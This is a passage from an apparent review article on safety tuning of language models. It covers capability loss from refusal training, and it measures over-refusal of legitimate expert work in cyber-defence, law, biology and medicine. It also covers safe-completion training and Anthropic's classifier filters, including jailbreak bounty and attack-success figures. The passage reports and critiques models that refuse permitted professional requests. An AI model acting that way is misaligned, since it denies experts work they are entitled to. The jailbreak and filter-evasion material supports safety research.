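In a test of this idea, s1.1-7B rewrote the safety data in its own words before being trained on it. The training data kept the original text wherever the rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model's average was 48.7%, compared with 18.5% with the original data and 57.8% before any safety tuning. The model stayed nearly as safe, with 96.3% safe responses instead of 99.5%. The benefit varied by dataset. Rewriting raised the average from 21.1% to 42.3% for R1-ACT, but only from 40.7% to 44.1% for STAR-1, a set with long reasoning based on written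 policies.

They also varied how many of the 600 examples were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. A separate run on what seems to be the same 600 unrewritten examples gave 16.4%, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the direction is clear. The Safety Tax results fit this pattern. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model wrote SafeChain's refusals, and the DeepSeek model lost far less accuracy from training on them than s1.1 or LIMO did.

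The shortness of the refusals is probably not the main cause of the lost accuracy, although a thousand examples of "I should not answer this question!" could plausibly teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning. Rewriting the thoughts recovered most of the accuracy, yet in the example that Xie and colleagues print, the rewritten thought, "For safety, I must not answer this question", is not meaningfully longer than the original.

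Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, identify another cause of capability loss, one that would remain even if the model wrote all its own training data. They compared a model's word-by-word predictions with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the response and fairly little after the thirtieth. Openers such as "Sure" and "Here" stood out, because a response that starts with "Sure" usually goes on to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in a refusal the same weight, so much of the training changes text that comes after the opening has largely determined whether the model complies. *EOPSA* (2026), a follow-up, reports that about 80% of the training signal falls in roughly 8% of the tokens, and attributes the distortion of general ability to irrelevant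 changes of style in the rest.

The order of training may also matter. In the pipeline that Huang and colleagues studied, safety training comes last and includes no mathematics, so nothing in that stage protects what the model learned earlier. They describe the pipeline as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made its R1 model, but the passage they quote from DeepSeek's report describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

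*Alignment Pretraining* moved alignment material earlier, into the main training run, and still found that average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Factual knowledge and instruction-following held up, while some reasoning scores dropped. Some of the models were also trained on data in a different order, which may explain part of the change.

### Training methods that lose less

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, worked with five distilled models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on output from the full-size R1. They gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse when it detected a clear risk, then discarded any answer that didn't refuse. The remaining 15,000 examples were in a style the smaller models already shared with R1.

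The 32-billion-parameter model's average over five tests rose slightly, from 69.65% to 70.32%, but only because its score on TruthfulQA, which measures how truthful a model's answers are, rose from 64.30% to 71.93%. Its average on the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and coding, fell by about one point. The 14-billion model gained about a point on those four, and the three smaller models lost between one and two. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell at every size, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The claim of safety "without Compromising Reasoning Capability" in the paper's subtitle is slightly overstated, but the losses are far smaller than those from DirectRefusal.

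The familiar style of the data may not fully explain the smaller loss of capability. Zhang and colleagues made one pass over their examples, where Huang and colleagues made five, and used a learning rate one tenth as high. Those settings would probably have done less damage with any data.

Safety tuning cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model fully answered from 90.0% to 9.6%, while its MATH-500 score rose from 93.73% to 94.93%. A model can therefore stop fully answering most harmless prompts with certain wording without refusing ordinary mathematics problems, which weakens the case that refusals explain most of the Safety Tax results.

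**Low-rank tuning.** Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the short, foreign DirectRefusal data and restricted what the training could change. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its strength. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while low-rank tuning with r = 1 adjusts 8,192.

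The method suits refusals because earlier research suggests that refusing depends on only a few directions inside a model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full tuning had spread its changes over dozens of directions in most layers of the model they examined. Their low-rank models became about as safe as the fully tuned ones and stayed close to the original models in mathematics, science and coding. Their plots show slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, and some gains for the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not measure over-refusal separately. But a refusal counts as a failure in their tests, so scores near the original suggest that the tuning caused few refusals or worse answers on those questions.

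They also analyze a much simpler mathematical model, in which both the original skill and the safety task are linear maps. Let C be the error from learning nothing about a task. Full tuning on the safety task leaves an error of at least C on the original skill, which means it has forgotten the skill completely. Low-rank tuning leaves an error of at most about

C × Δ / D

Here Δ is how far the rank exceeds what the safety task needs, and D measures how many directions the original skill is spread over. If safety needs rank 1, the developer uses rank 2, and D is 100, the model loses about 1% of C. If D is 2, it may lose half. Low-rank tuning should therefore protect complex skills better than simple ones. This prediction comes from a linear model, which is much simpler than a language model, but it held in the one case Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without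 reasoning training, low-rank tuning no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness.

Xie and colleagues got mixed results with a version of low-rank tuning. When they used their rewritten data, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2%, slightly above its original 57.8%, with 98.7% safe responses. With the unrewritten DirectRefusal data, the three main safety scores did not change, so the training seems to have had almost no effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got strong refusals from that dataset, perhaps because their learning rate was five times as high.

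OPSA, a method from Fu and colleagues, trains a model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the model processes the same prompt and answer with an added instruction to refuse harmful prompts and help with benign ones. At each token, training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's, so it changes almost nothing where the two already agree.

They compared OPSA with SafeChain and with the method in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has a model write its own refusals and then uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on them. The table below averages the scores on three mathematics and science tests. It omits the two coding tests because those followed SafeChain's coding procedure, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman criticise.

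| Model | Before tuning | SafeChain data | Self-written data | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.9 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.8 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 74.1 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Every model loses some capability with OPSA, but less than with the other methods, and less than three points for all but the smallest model. Including the coding tests makes Qwen3-8B appear to gain 2.5 points from OPSA and lose nothing from SafeChain, because higher coding scores offset small losses on the other tests.

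Larger models seem to lose less capability in some cases. With SafeChain data, the loss among the Qwen3 models shrinks from 11 points to 6 and then to less than 2 as the models get larger. The R1-Distill models show no such pattern. In the DirectRefusal experiments by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B lost about 47 points and s1.1-32B lost about 26 on the three tests both models took, and 26 points is still a very large loss.

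Fu and colleagues measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts. This is better practice than most, but their ability scores still include refusals. OPSA usually caused fewer needless refusals than the self-written data did. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, refusing none of one set before OPSA and about a fifth of it after.

### Whether capability training erodes safety

Before any safety tuning, reasoning training had raised s1.1-32B's share of harmful answers from 16.70% to 60.40%. If developers could teach reasoning without this side effect, they would need less safety tuning afterwards, so the model would lose less of its ability.

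*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, compared two ways of teaching a model mathematics and coding. The first was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The second was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model tries a problem and gets a reward only if a program confirms the answer. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.828, while reinforcement learning changed it by −0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On a simple harmful-or-not measure, the harmful rate rose by about 25 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and fell by about 3 with reinforcement learning.

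Their theory treats an answer as one of many possible paths. Reinforcement learning makes a path more likely when it tends to lead to a correct solution, giving it a weight w that grows with its success rate. If s is the probability that a path is safe, then

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how closely safety and success go together, and the denominator is the average weight. If success at mathematics is independent of safety, the covariance is zero and so is the change. That independence is an assumption, and it would not hold for a task that rewarded successful break-ins.

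The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show that the training method caused it. One of the two fine-tuned models was s1.1-32B, already known for its large loss of safety. Some of the reinforcement-learning runs started from base models, which had probably had little safety tuning to lose. The two groups were also trained on different problems.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) found in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* that models of 7 to 32 billion parameters became notably less helpful and less harmless as they acquired reasoning ability. Professional training can also make a model less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a version with extra medical training scored 4.50. A hospital that trains an open model for medical work may therefore have to restore its safety afterwards, and the model could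 lose some of its new medical skill as a result.

### Medicine, law and finance

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, come closest to measuring that effect. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow safety policies in medicine, law and finance, and tested its professional knowledge before and after. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers with their own method, which resembles OPSA. Their method gives the safety policy to a copy of the model, and the model being trained learns from that copy to behave the same way without the policy.

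On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the original model scored 58.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 46.0%, a loss that would matter to a clinician, while the new method lowered it only to 57.3%. On FinanceBench, which tests questions about company finances, the score fell from 42.00% to 35.33% with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed at 42.00% with the new method.

Refusals could account for nearly all of the finance loss. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of safe financial requests the model answered from 99.94% to 85.63%. If the fine-tuned model refused FinanceBench questions as often as it refused these requests, and answered the rest as well as before, it would score about 36.0%, close to the 35.33% they measured. This is only a rough check because the two sets of questions are different, but it shows how easily a study can report refusals as lost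 knowledge.

*PolicyAlign* and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) both find that the cost depends on the method and the field. *You Snooze, You Lose* describes several ways to restore safety in specialised models. One made a Qwen2.5-7B expert safer across eight fields but sharply reduced its legal and financial knowledge. Another kept nearly all the knowledge but did not reliably stop harmful answers where harmful and benign information overlap, as in dual-use work. A third matched the safety of the first and kept a comparable amount of knowledge. An average over general tests can hide such differences. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), for instance, fine-tuning on psychologically informed refusals lowered one general benchmark by about 4 points and raised another by 3.

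For a virologist, the most relevant evidence here is GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology. The largest RealSafe-R1 model scored 61.45% on it both before and after tuning. For an incident responder, the most relevant evidence is the coding tests, where the same training caused small losses. Neither closely matches the expert's work. Safety data concentrate on topics such as pathogens and malware, so any damage may concentrate there too, and a general science or programming test could miss it.

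### From academic experiments to released models

Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal stage consisted entirely of refusals, which is rare among commercial developers. The safety dataset listed for Olmo 3 makes up only about 0.5% of its fine-tuning examples, and the rest keep training the model to be useful. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which large developers use as well. Xie and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 7 billion parameters and call for tests at 70 billion and above.

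These are good reasons to expect a smaller loss in a carefully made commercial model, but they don't show how large the loss is. Measuring it directly requires two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, and outsiders usually get only the finished one. If a developer mixes safety training with the rest of the training, there may be no version without it, and the developer would have to train a second model to make the comparison. Scores from different papers can't replace this comparison, because they can differ widely even for the same model on the same test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, Xie and colleagues report 19.2% and Wu and colleagues report 53.4%.

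A developer can also avoid some of the loss by training less safety into the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's own safety as moderate compared with other leading models, and as superior only when the model is combined with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. People who download the weights don't get that system, so they get only the moderate level of safety.

Capability loss is therefore a weaker argument for light tuning than it first appears. A skilled developer can probably train in refusals with little loss of general ability. A deployer who adds refusals to a lightly tuned model is more likely to have a thousand examples, one afternoon and no mathematics in the training data, which is close to the recipe that reduced capability the most. If that deployer is a hospital or a small security firm, a separate filter would be less likely to make the model's answers worse.

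## How often safety-tuned models refuse legitimate expert work

If a careful developer can train in refusals with little loss of ability, experts lose most from the refusals themselves (r in the earlier formula). There is no single figure for r, because the rate depends on the model, the field and how the expert phrases the request. One of Meta's Llama models refused none of the harmless protein-design requests in a 2026 test, while a smaller one refused 69% of paragraphs from court judgments. The rate also depends, more than the headline figures suggest, on what the researchers counted as a refusal.

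### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that the students sent to language models. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The researchers treat every refusal as a mistake because the contest authorizes this work.

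Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described as the safety-focused model, refused 19.5% of requests. GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 6.6%. The total of 2,390 is not divisible by three, so the models probably did not all receive the same requests, and differences in the requests may explain part of the gap.

The rates also varied widely by task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
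|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a machine's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis mostly reflects how a program sorted the requests, so it is weak evidence that models will help an incident responder explain a log. The program assigned each request to the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. A request about a log that mentioned malware, a breach or a password would have gone into an earlier category.

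Another program labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained certain set phrases, such as "I can't help" or a reference to guidelines. It was meant to catch flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers, and the 12.2% combines all three. The phrases also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might well appear in a good analysis of a suspicious file, so the 34.3% for malware analysis may be too high.

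Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, the humans marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this is doubtful. They describe the sample as random, yet the program marked only 12.2% of all replies as refusals, so the sample had a much larger share of flagged replies than the full set. The published figures imply 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged replies and 5 missed refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. If those error rates hold for the full set, the misses roughly cancel the false alarms, and the true rate is about 12%. Five missed refusals are too few to be sure of that, and even if the overall rate is about right, the rates for particular tasks may not be.

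In the best-known result, the models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests without one. Campbell and colleagues did not match requests across the two groups, which they call semantically equivalent, so students who wrote "payload" may also have made riskier requests.

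Refusals seem to depend on a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones, not just on particular words, so a defender can't easily prevent a refusal by avoiding a word. In a further test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the listed words and any claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

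The study can't show how many refusals came from the models themselves, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are hosted and their providers may have run filters. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) offers a way to tell the two apart: error messages and identical canned replies suggest a filter, while refusals in varied wording suggest the model. Campbell and colleagues did not sort their refusals this way, and their phrase search could have missed a bare error message. The 6.6% for Llama is the study's closest estimate of the rate of trained-in refusals, assuming its host added no filter.

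The study is good evidence that defenders run into refusals in real work. But all three models date from 2024 and the only setting is a student contest, so it is weak evidence for how often a professional would meet a refusal today. The researchers also set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its score but report no result, so it isn't clear whether refusals lowered any team's score.

### Stating a profession can backfire

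Explaining the job, the natural reply to a refusal, might have made refusals more likely in the competition data. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. They refused 50% of requests that contained both such a mention and an attack-related word, though the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

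Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers often pose as security researchers. To test this, they had a language model rewrite requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting the requests that had been refused. If they retried only those, the rate would almost certainly have fallen anyway, since some refused requests will pass on any second attempt. One rewritten request was for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, which a model might understandably hesitate over no matter who is asking.

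Lawyers provide a cleaner test. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran four small open-weight models on their own machine, as a court might do to keep case files private. No provider's filter could interfere. They took 1,652 paragraphs of facts from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and asked each model to extract the key information. They did this with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, adapted from prompts that such a court really uses. These are the refusal rates, in percent:

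| Language and opening | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role stated | 18.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| English, role stated | 69.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| French, no role stated | 12.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| French, role stated | 23.4 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| German, no role stated | 25.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| German, role stated | 28.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

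The text was the same each time, so the role must have caused the increases for Llama and Apertus. On a separate set of invented prompts, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal introduction than after an explicit instruction to ignore their restrictions, and Kucherenko and colleagues don't know why.

Refusals would be a serious problem for a court using Llama 3.1 but hardly noticeable for one using Qwen3. This result is a stronger argument for testing a model before deployment, on the actual work and with the language and instructions staff will use, than against trained-in refusals in general.

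In medicine, models seem more willing to help when a request is framed as coming from an expert. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presents 22 clinical cases in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no psychiatrist to renew the prescription. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five attempts, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it supplied a schedule all five times.

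Answers to doctors scored an average of 0.38 points better across five models on a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omissions. A second automated judge, which agreed with two physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, measured a difference of 0.22. Gringras chose cases in which caution conflicted with medical need, so the gap's size may not carry over to ordinary consultations.

The medical result doesn't necessarily contradict the other two. The doctor's version changed the whole question, including its vocabulary, the presence of a supervising clinician, and some clinical details. The Swiss researchers only added a claim of status before an unchanged text. Models may respond well to a request that reads like professional work, but badly to a credential attached to one that doesn't.

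Neither kind of evidence lets a model verify anything. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes setting refusal policy without relying on stated intent. The policy would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack, and how much damage could follow, against how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need such help. A request's technical complexity affects both the risks and the benefits. Under this policy, stating a profession would neither help nor hurt an expert.

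### Biology

Biologists face the widest spread of refusal rates. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 specialists write 61 routine tasks based on published research. One task calls for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. The researchers tested ten hosted models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%.

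The researchers also counted the filter's refusals separately from the model's, which the cyber-defence study did not do. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%, or about 7% of those that reached it. The model might have refused a larger share without the filter, which probably removed many of the most worrying-looking tasks first. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, the model refused 20% of all tasks, or a third of those it received.

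The two companies behind the benchmark, LatchBio and American Wetware, work in biotechnology and would benefit from fewer refusals. But Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a developer could reasonably choose to refuse some.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests open-weight models with prompts that ask for help with protein design. The prompts keep the task constant and change the target, which is a human protein in the harmless version and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen in the dual-use version. Fifteen further prompts ask outright for something harmful, to check that models refuse when they should. The table gives refusal rates in percent for seven of the open-weight models.

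| Model | Harmless target | Dual-use target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6 | 8.9 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 73.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4 | 6.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 is close to useless for this work, and it hardly distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 never refuse a biologist's legitimate requests, but they also help with almost everything they should refuse. Nemotron refused nearly nine in ten openly harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so a model can have a low r and still have safeguards.

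Nemotron also answered most of the dual-use requests, at least in part, which would please virologists but might concern biosecurity officials. Weidener and colleagues generated their prompts from templates, so the rates don't measure how often biologists are refused in practice. They also accessed every model through an online service, so a provider's filter could have added refusals, even for open-weight models.

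### Medicine and content moderation

Models rarely refuse written medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four hosted models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%. Of the 20 models in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), 18 refused none of 610 mental-health conversations, and Claude Opus 5 refused ten. Those ten were mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice. The refusal rate across all users can therefore be low even when the few refusals mostly affect professionals.

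Getting answers about images has been harder. In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o never gave an answer for 28% of brain-scan slices, even after repeated requests, while Grok and Gemini answered for every slice. GPT-4o sometimes cited ethics and sometimes said it could not decide, even about the same slice, so it is hard to know how much of the 28% is due to safety training and how much to uncertainty about the image. When the model is uncertain, a radiologist might prefer no answer to a guess.

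*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, which examines how Fable 5's filters reroute health questions, notes that researchers have rarely measured wrongful refusals in medicine. The existing measurements are easy to misread. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it hit the output length limit. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment recommendations, uses "clinical over-refusal" for cases where a model answers but assigns the wrong label.

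Content moderators have to work with hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, seven of them open-weight, to rewrite real hateful posts in neutral language. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time. The study counted rewrites with added moral advice as refusals, although a moderator who found the advice irritating could still use them.

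The refusal rate depended as much on the posts as on the model. Mixtral, an open-weight model, refused 3.7% of posts from one collection and 32.5% from another that had many more references to social groups. Posts about nationality, religion and political ideology were overrepresented among the refusals. Swearing mattered less, and only about a fifth of the refused posts in the second collection contained any.

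Models may refuse less often when asked to classify hateful material than when asked to rewrite it. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that most models almost never refused to detect hateful memes, although GPT-5 sometimes did.

### Why invented prompts are a poor guide

Much of the earlier research on over-refusal used invented prompts rather than prompts from real work. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. OR-Bench (2024) expanded this approach to 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories. Both helped establish that over-refusal exists, and developers can use them to detect when a model has become far too cautious.

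The prompts in these sets are harmless once the model understands them properly. Many expert requests still carry some danger when understood correctly, such as a malware analyst's question about how malicious code works. A model could learn every innocent sense of "kill" and still refuse the analyst. *OR-Bench* explicitly excludes dual-use requests as a separate problem. This was a reasonable choice, but it leaves out the cases that matter most to virologists and incident responders.

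Experts also paste in logs, attach sequence files and refer to earlier results, while a benchmark prompt is usually a sentence or two. Benchmark prompts are invented, not sampled from experts' daily work, so a 10% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a model will refuse 10% of an expert's requests.

The Swiss court study tested both benchmark prompts and court text, so the two can be compared directly. With the supreme-court introduction, Gemma 4 refused more than 6% of the French *OR-Bench* prompts but only 0.1% of the French court paragraphs. Anyone relying on the benchmark would have overestimated how often the model refuses court text.

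Tests built from invented prompts don't agree well with each other either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts in *OR-Bench* but 4.22% in *XSTest*. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared both with a newer test that generates borderline questions. The *XSTest* ranking of models had a weak negative correlation with the newer test's ranking (about −0.16). The *OR-Bench* ranking matched it fairly well (about 0.6), but *OR-Bench* and the newer test both use generated questions.

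The studies also conflict on whether more caution necessarily makes a model less helpful. In *SSP-Bench*, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused many more benign ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no relation between wrongly refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. In their tests, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. At least among small open models, then, a developer can do much better or worse on both at once.

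### Training that judges the answer

OpenAI's response to over-refusal is to stop training the model to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose among three responses. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer it writes:

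reward = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks OpenAI's policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h. With invented scores, a cautious overview might have h = 0.6 and s = 1 and get a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both the detailed answer and the refusal. Useful alternatives also count towards h, so the model can score well without doing what the user asked.

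Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model in the style of OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in this part of the training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, the version trained with the new method gave safer and slightly more helpful answers to dual-use requests than the refusal-trained version. Helpfulness rose by far the most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale, where the new version gave explanations and alternatives instead of flat refusals. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the new version was about as safe as the old one and roughly half a point more helpful.

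Human reviewers, working without OpenAI's policy, found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. Results for the released models also favored the newer one, though the models differed in many other ways. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than the earlier o3 on dual-use prompts. When it gave an unsafe answer about biology, the potential harm was moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

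These are real improvements for most users, but the helpfulness scores can mislead an expert. The automated scoring averaged helpfulness only over answers it had judged safe. If o3 gave a professional the exact detail needed and the grader called that unsafe, the answer lowered o3's safety score and was excluded from its helpfulness average. OpenAI also recruited human reviewers who had done well on knowledge-worker tasks, but they may not have been specialists who could tell what an answer had left out.

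The paper's example shows what a professional can lose. A user asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely, in wording that could come from a fireworks technician. The older o3 calculated them. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, recommended the relevant safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and certified equipment, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. A licensed technician can probably manage with that, and the manufacturer's figures are more reliable than a model's. But an incident responder trying to work out what an intruder's script does has no manufacturer's documentation to consult.

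A simple count of refusals would miss answers that are only partly helpful. On the dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the time and complied in full only 16.2% of the time. In 64.3% of cases, it addressed the task but left out something substantial.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them open-weight, on 115 tasks that each came in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Even high-level answers to dual-use requests were often unsafe, because an overview can reveal a weak point without giving any instructions. Answers were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that. Small changes in wording could also move a model from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

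On dual-use prompts, the hosted GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 0.56 on a measure that multiplies safety by helpfulness, so an open-weight model can do fairly well. GPT-5.4 wrote these prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, so the scores have the same weakness as other invented tests. An unsafe answer also earns no credit, even if a qualified person could have used it properly.

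The finding about safer tasks is awkward for experts because the responses that best prevent harm often answer a different question from the one they asked. This training can replace many pointless refusals with useful help, and developers can use it on open-weight models as well as hosted ones. But it limits answers to what would be safe to tell anyone who might send the same prompt, so a virologist gets no more detail than anyone else.

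## How separate filters compare with trained-in refusals

With safe-completion training, a single model still judges every request and writes every answer, whereas a separate filter takes over part of the judging. The best filters stop far more deliberate misuse than trained-in refusals do, and their operators can correct them faster. Legitimate experts benefit much less from filters. Filters also make many of their mistakes on technical subjects, and when a company adds one to an already cautious model, either the model or the filter can wrongly refuse a request.

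### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filter starts from a list of rules in plain English, which the company calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted topics include purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each topic. The researchers added translated and reworded copies, then trained two classifiers on all of it. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway.

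The permitted examples protect innocent users and also help the filter stop attacks. When the researchers left these examples out, the filter stopped far fewer attacks, probably because it could no longer tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry at the thresholds they had to use.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the first version of its filter, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people made serious attempts over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

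For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers added permitted topics and training data and reset the thresholds. On a large set of machine-generated attacks, the success rate fell from 86% for the safety-tuned model alone to under 5% with the filter. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the filter increased computation by 23.7%.

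That cost was the main target of the successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The researchers made three changes. They replaced the separate checks with one classifier that judges each answer together with the request behind it. Then they put a cheap classifier in front, so that the expensive one handles only suspicious cases. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes:

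score = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger a block, which should help people who use such words often in their work.

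In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides. The researchers compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
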